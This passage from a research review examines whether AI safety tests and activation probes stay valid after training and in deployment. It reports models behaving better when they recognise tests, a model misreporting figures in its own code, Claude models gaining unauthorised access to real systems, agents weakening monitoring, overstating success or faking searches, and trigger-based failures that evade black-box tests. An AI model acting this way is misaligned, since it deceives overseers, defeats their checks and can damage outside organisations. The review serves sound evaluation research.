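Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the signal rather than erased it. Duan then tried a repair that needs no labels. He ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the frozen probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, where repair meant recovering half the lost AUC or exceeding 0.70. Recovery often exceeded this standard. Privacy probes, for example, returned to AUCs between 0.853 and 0.861, against 0.855 before the update.

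The map corrects the measuring mechanism but leaves every other selection node in place, so it cannot make a probe trained on short prompts suitable for long ones. If training has changed what the model takes to be true, the map may also remove some of the evidence of that change, because it makes the new activations resemble the old ones. This is a small concern for harmful requests, whose labels do not depend on the model, and a larger one for dishonesty. Duan did not test dishonesty, but in a small check of 12 cases, probes that read the model's responses lost more than probes that read prompts (0.082 against 0.030).

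### What a transport claim would require

In the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should state the exact quantity they are estimating, the interventions needed to estimate it, and the alternative explanations their evidence cannot rule out. A successful probe shows that a property is associated with the model's activations, but not that the model uses the property or that changing the activations along v would change the answer. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported.

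The opposing, pragmatic view is that success on well-chosen test tasks is enough to justify using a method. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success is informative only if the tests rule out explanations that would work there and fail elsewhere. The pragmatists are partly right about monitors, because a reading can be useful even if the model ignores the property. Laubrock's models, for example, made little use of the authorship information in their answers, yet probes could still find it after post-training. But whether a reading will remain accurate after the next round of training is a causal question, and good accuracy on one model does not answer it.

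Joshi and colleagues propose transportability as a theory of when edits to a model will generalise, and ask whether its criteria could predict this before anyone makes the edit. Applying the theory to probes would require a narrower claim than "this probe detects dishonesty". A study would have to name a quantity, such as the probability that an answer is dishonest given a score above a fixed threshold, and list the mechanisms that may change. It would then vary these separately by running old texts through the new model and new texts through the old one. Finally, it would test the new model on its own answers, using labels that are valid for that model. Tsatsos's experiment comes close to this design for prompts. The deception studies changed the task but not the model, so they don't show whether a dishonesty probe still works after further training.

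Duan also tests a statistical alternative that predicts the loss from features of the probe, the base model and the planned update. For types of update missing from its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average of past losses. The predictions help a developer decide which probes to recheck first, but Duan warns against using them in place of the recheck.

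### Probes in production

Google DeepMind has deployed probes for cyber misuse in Gemini, drawing on work by Kramár and colleagues, who also recommend passing uncertain cases to a language model that reads the text. One such combination had a lower error rate than either classifier alone while sending only 8% of cases to the language model. It offers limited protection against an outdated probe, however, because cases that the probe confidently misclassifies never reach the language model.

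Lindsey (2026) writes in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* of 3 December that monitoring internal activations has become more urgent because models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI has likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to Lindsey, Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens, during both training and deployment.

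## Pre-deployment safety tests of language models

Before releasing a language model, developers test it on prompts meant to bring out harmful answers, deception and other failures. The test results are the proxy, and the goal is a low rate of harm in real use. If the model is not trained further between testing and release, the policy stays the same, but the contexts differ. Users ask for things that testers did not think of, and a model working on a long task must also deal with the results of its own earlier actions.

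In the selection diagram, the request X affects both the output A and the harm G, and A affects G. The cue T is any other feature of the context that marks the situation as a test, such as exam-style formatting or an implausible story. Selection nodes point at X and T, but not at A.

If the model does not react to the cue, there is no arrow from T to A, and holding the request fixed blocks every path from the selection nodes to harm. Testers can then transfer their results by reweighting them to match the real mix of requests, as the Los Angeles results were reweighted to match New York's age distribution.

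If the model does react to the cue, the path S → T → A → G stays open. Holding T fixed as well would close it, but testers would then need the rate of harm when the cue is absent. They can't measure that rate if every test carries the cue, however well the requests match.

Long tasks add another mechanism, the environment's response to each action. If tools and users respond as they do in real use, the same model starting from the same requests will reach the same later situations in the same proportions. If testers simulate the tools, the environment's response needs its own selection node because it may differ from real use, and matching the opening requests is no longer enough to match the later situations.

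### What a clean record proves

A model that fails on a proportion p of requests will pass n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. So if a model passes all 3,000 tests, its failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This limit applies to requests drawn the same way as the test requests.

Now let w be the density ratio between deployment and the tests, here for contexts instead of outputs. Reweighting the test results by w shows that

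P∗(failure) ≤ w_max · P(failure).

If deployment makes some cases up to 50 times as likely, the limit rises from 0.1% to 5%. The tests provide no limit if deployment includes cases that could not have occurred in them.

For example, suppose that requests to delete files make up 1% of the tests and half of real use. Only 30 of the 3,000 tests cover them, and 30 clean tests rule out only failure rates above about 9.5% on those requests. At half of real use, these requests alone could produce an overall failure rate of nearly 5%. With 3,000 clean tests drawn in the real proportions, the upper bound would return to 0.1%, but the developer has to know those proportions.

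The calculation is also valid only if the tests are independent and the grader is perfect. If the 3,000 prompts are variants of 30 templates, and all variants of a template pass or fail together, the limit is again 9.5%. A grader that misses half of all failures doubles the limit to 0.2%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines how much a test with no failures should change an estimate of a model's failure rate. If a model passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, and failure rates of 1% and 0.5% seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of the lower rate rises from 50% to 93%. If the two possible rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, it rises only to 56%. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough to test for common harms, but orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones.

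Testers can learn more from better attacks than from extra prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of testers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt by that team is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts in the comparison of 0.1% with 0.05%. But a team that would succeed equally often against both kinds of model would learn nothing from failing, so an attack's success rate alone does not show how good a test it is.

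### When a model recognises a test

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that it has become harder to test models reliably before release, partly because they more often distinguish tests from real use.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that directly measured the effect of a cue. The task tempted models to cheat, and some runs opened with an extra sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

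Since only the cue changed, the drop measures how strongly T affects A. A developer whose tests all contained that sentence would have measured 7% and could not have recovered the 34% by reweighting those runs. peralice describes the result as very tentative. It comes from one task, and an explicit announcement is more obvious than most cues.

On peralice's wider benchmark of such temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against about 30% for the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 may cheat less, or it may be better at recognising planted temptations. It did cheat on a task from a public benchmark whose flaws nobody had planted. Some of its cheating was also hard to spot because it had misreported the numbers in its own code. When peralice first skimmed the runs the graders had flagged, the flags looked like mistakes.

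A cue that a situation is a test can also be false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. An attack that does no damage in a simulation can damage a real company, so a selection node points at the harm itself. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Testers therefore need to know how a model behaves when it treats a real situation as a test, as well as the reverse.

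### Failures that depend on a rare feature

Tests can miss a model's failures even if the model never detects that it is being tested. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies black-box tests, in which the tester sees a model's outputs but not its internal workings. The models it considers misbehave only when a certain feature, the trigger, is present. The trigger occurs in a share ε of the tests and a larger share δ of real use.

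Compare this model with a safe one that behaves identically whenever the trigger is absent. In m random tests, the trigger never appears with probability (1 − ε)^m. The two models then produce the same record, so any estimate of risk must be wrong for at least one of them. Srivastava proves that for one of the two models, the average error of any estimate is at least

(δ · L / 4) · (1 − ε)^m,

where L is the difference in average loss between cases with the trigger and cases without it. If the trigger occurs in one test in a thousand and half of real use, and always causes a failure that otherwise never happens, 100 tests leave an average error of at least 11 percentage points. (The same argument supports a limit twice as high. When the records are identical, the best guess is halfway between the two risks, and it is wrong by half the difference whichever model is being tested.) It takes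 about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of meeting the trigger even once.

The trigger can arise without anyone planting it. Srivastava's examples include a chatbot tested on few abusive messages and then used by people who write almost only abusive messages, and a self-driving car tested on few snowy roads and then sold to someone in a snowy region.

Choosing each test in the light of earlier results does not help in the worst case. If the trigger set is random, every new test has the same chance ε of hitting it. The damage in this case is also limited, because a random trigger is on average as rare in deployment as in the tests. With ε at one in a thousand, the guaranteed error is at most 0.025 percentage points. To make a trigger common in deployment but practically impossible to find, Srivastava uses cryptography and assumes that the deployment environment holds a secret key. That assumption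 is a reasonable model of sabotage, but less so of ordinary failures, which often have patterns that a skilled tester can look for.

Srivastava also shows that an activation probe can make the risk measurable. But the theorem requires samples from deployment, and a tester who had those could estimate the risk by scoring the model's outputs on them and taking the average. Scoring 738 cases is enough to get within five percentage points with 95% confidence. The theorem requires about 62,000 deployment samples, even if the probe catches 90% of triggers and wrongly flags only 10% of other cases. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having deployment samples.

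### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI has tried to test new models before release on inputs like those they will receive in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. A language-model grader then counted failures of 20 kinds. After release, the team ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compared the rates. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. It tests whether the failure rates the grader finds in simulation predict those it finds in real use, but it cannot reveal failures that the grader misses in both.

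Reusing real conversations removed most of the cues. The table gives three measures of test recognition for GPT-5.2.

| | Real use | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate GPT-5.2 detector classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about how its work is overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

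In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. In an actual forecast, a new model continues conversations that an older model wrote, and the change of style might be a cue.

The simulation's forecasts were informative but varied in accuracy. When a failure rate changed by at least half between releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts was right in 7. Those prompts also come from real use, as do many of the company's other traditional tests, according to OpenAI's summary of the work. But developers chose the challenging prompts because earlier models had failed on them, so they are not representative of the requests a new model will receive.

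For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the held-out production figures. On average, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 failures whose rates changed by at least half. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

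Williams and colleagues then separated errors caused by the test environment from those caused by differences in users' requests. They had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own production conversations, where only the environment could differ, and compared these with its replies in GPT-5.2's conversations. The largest errors came from the environment, including a mismatch between the testing software and the production system. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team warns that users' requests may not remain the smaller source of error when a new model can do things its predecessors could not.

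Tools are harder to reproduce, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, the team had another language model simulate the tools' responses. When this simulator had access to the original run, the matching code, past tool responses and read-only network services, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

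A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in one million simulated conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling riskier conversations more often and weighting the results to correct for this. They still recommend traditional tests for rare and severe failures, because even weighted sampling cannot cover situations that no earlier user created.

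### From chat to agents

Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They used five OpenAI models to regenerate the last reply in about 100,000 conversations and compared 19 failure rates with those in production. The predictions were wrong by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11, which is surprisingly good for data two to three years old.

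The method worked much less well for six kinds of failure in agentic work, where a model uses tools and carries out tasks over many steps. These include lying about tools and claiming to have finished incomplete work. The raw errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure, because the average error across all eight misalignment categories, including these six, was only 3.6-fold. But the agentic predictions were also significantly worse on a measure that allows for sampling noise.

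The likely reason is that WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without tools. A model could do well on every chat prompt and still misbehave as an agent, even if it recognised none of the prompts as a test. The comparison may understate the problem, since the production data came from ChatGPT, where agentic tasks are much less common than in Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

Agentic failure rates also vary between groups of users. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used language-model judges to examine 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public SWE-chat dataset and the rest from staff at Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study.

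| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening monitoring or review without permission | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overstating success | 1.8% | 0.1% |

The 0.0% means at most one case in 3,671 sessions, so the true rate is below about 0.13% with 95% confidence. The rate in SWE-chat was about 15 times that limit. Testing only on Transluce's sessions would therefore have greatly underestimated the rate in SWE-chat, even though the statistics were sound. The two groups used different mixes of models, so the difference may not be due to the users and tasks alone.

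Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning about self-driving cars in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. Companies report crashes and human takeovers, but nobody can rank their systems from these counts without knowing how many miles each system drove and how the roads and weather compared. Likewise, a language model with more users will produce more incidents even if it is no less safe.

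Developers have begun to build agentic tests from such incidents. In its account of safeguards for long-running models, OpenAI reports that it paused the internal deployment of a new model after several failures and turned them into tests. Improving the model's results on these tests also made it safer in deployment. OpenAI advises that tests should match real tasks in length as well as kind. An agent with a 0.1% failure rate per action has a 9.5% chance of at least one failure over a hundred independent actions, so a test of single actions can make it look much safer than it is. Tests built from incidents cover only failures that someone has noticed. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, looks for other failures by analysing how users respond when a model has done something wrong.

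### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a developer combines evidence of this kind. One section assesses misalignment, the possibility that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. It distinguishes *pervasive* misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour generally, from *context-dependent* misalignment, which would appear only in some situations.

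Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe pervasive misalignment that it does not know about. It cites

- experience with its earlier models;
- experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment;
- an examination of how it trained the current models;
- tests of the current models' alignment.

The evidence from earlier models has to carry over to models with different training, which puts a selection node at A. The alignment tests avoid that problem, but their results still have to carry over to new requests and to situations without test cues. For context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low, and argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder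 to find and more harmful than it expects. Its overall risk rating rose from "very low" in the previous report to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they based this judgement mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

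Evidence about capabilities can carry over from tests to deployment more easily than evidence about behaviour. If a model is unable to cause a catastrophe in any situation, testers do not need to know which situations it will meet. This argument requires tests that bring out everything the model can do, and Anthropic lists hidden capabilities among its uncertainties. Testers also have to make the argument again for each more capable model.

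Jurkovic and colleagues judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. By the same reasoning as in Kaur's calculation, if an assessment would find low risk for 95% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones, a finding of low risk would reduce the odds that a model is dangerous by only 16%. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. This weakens the argument that safeguards would catch what the tests had missed.

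The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had much more access, including extensive non-public data, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). That section covers the danger that AI systems will greatly speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's best task-based tests for this risk had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress.
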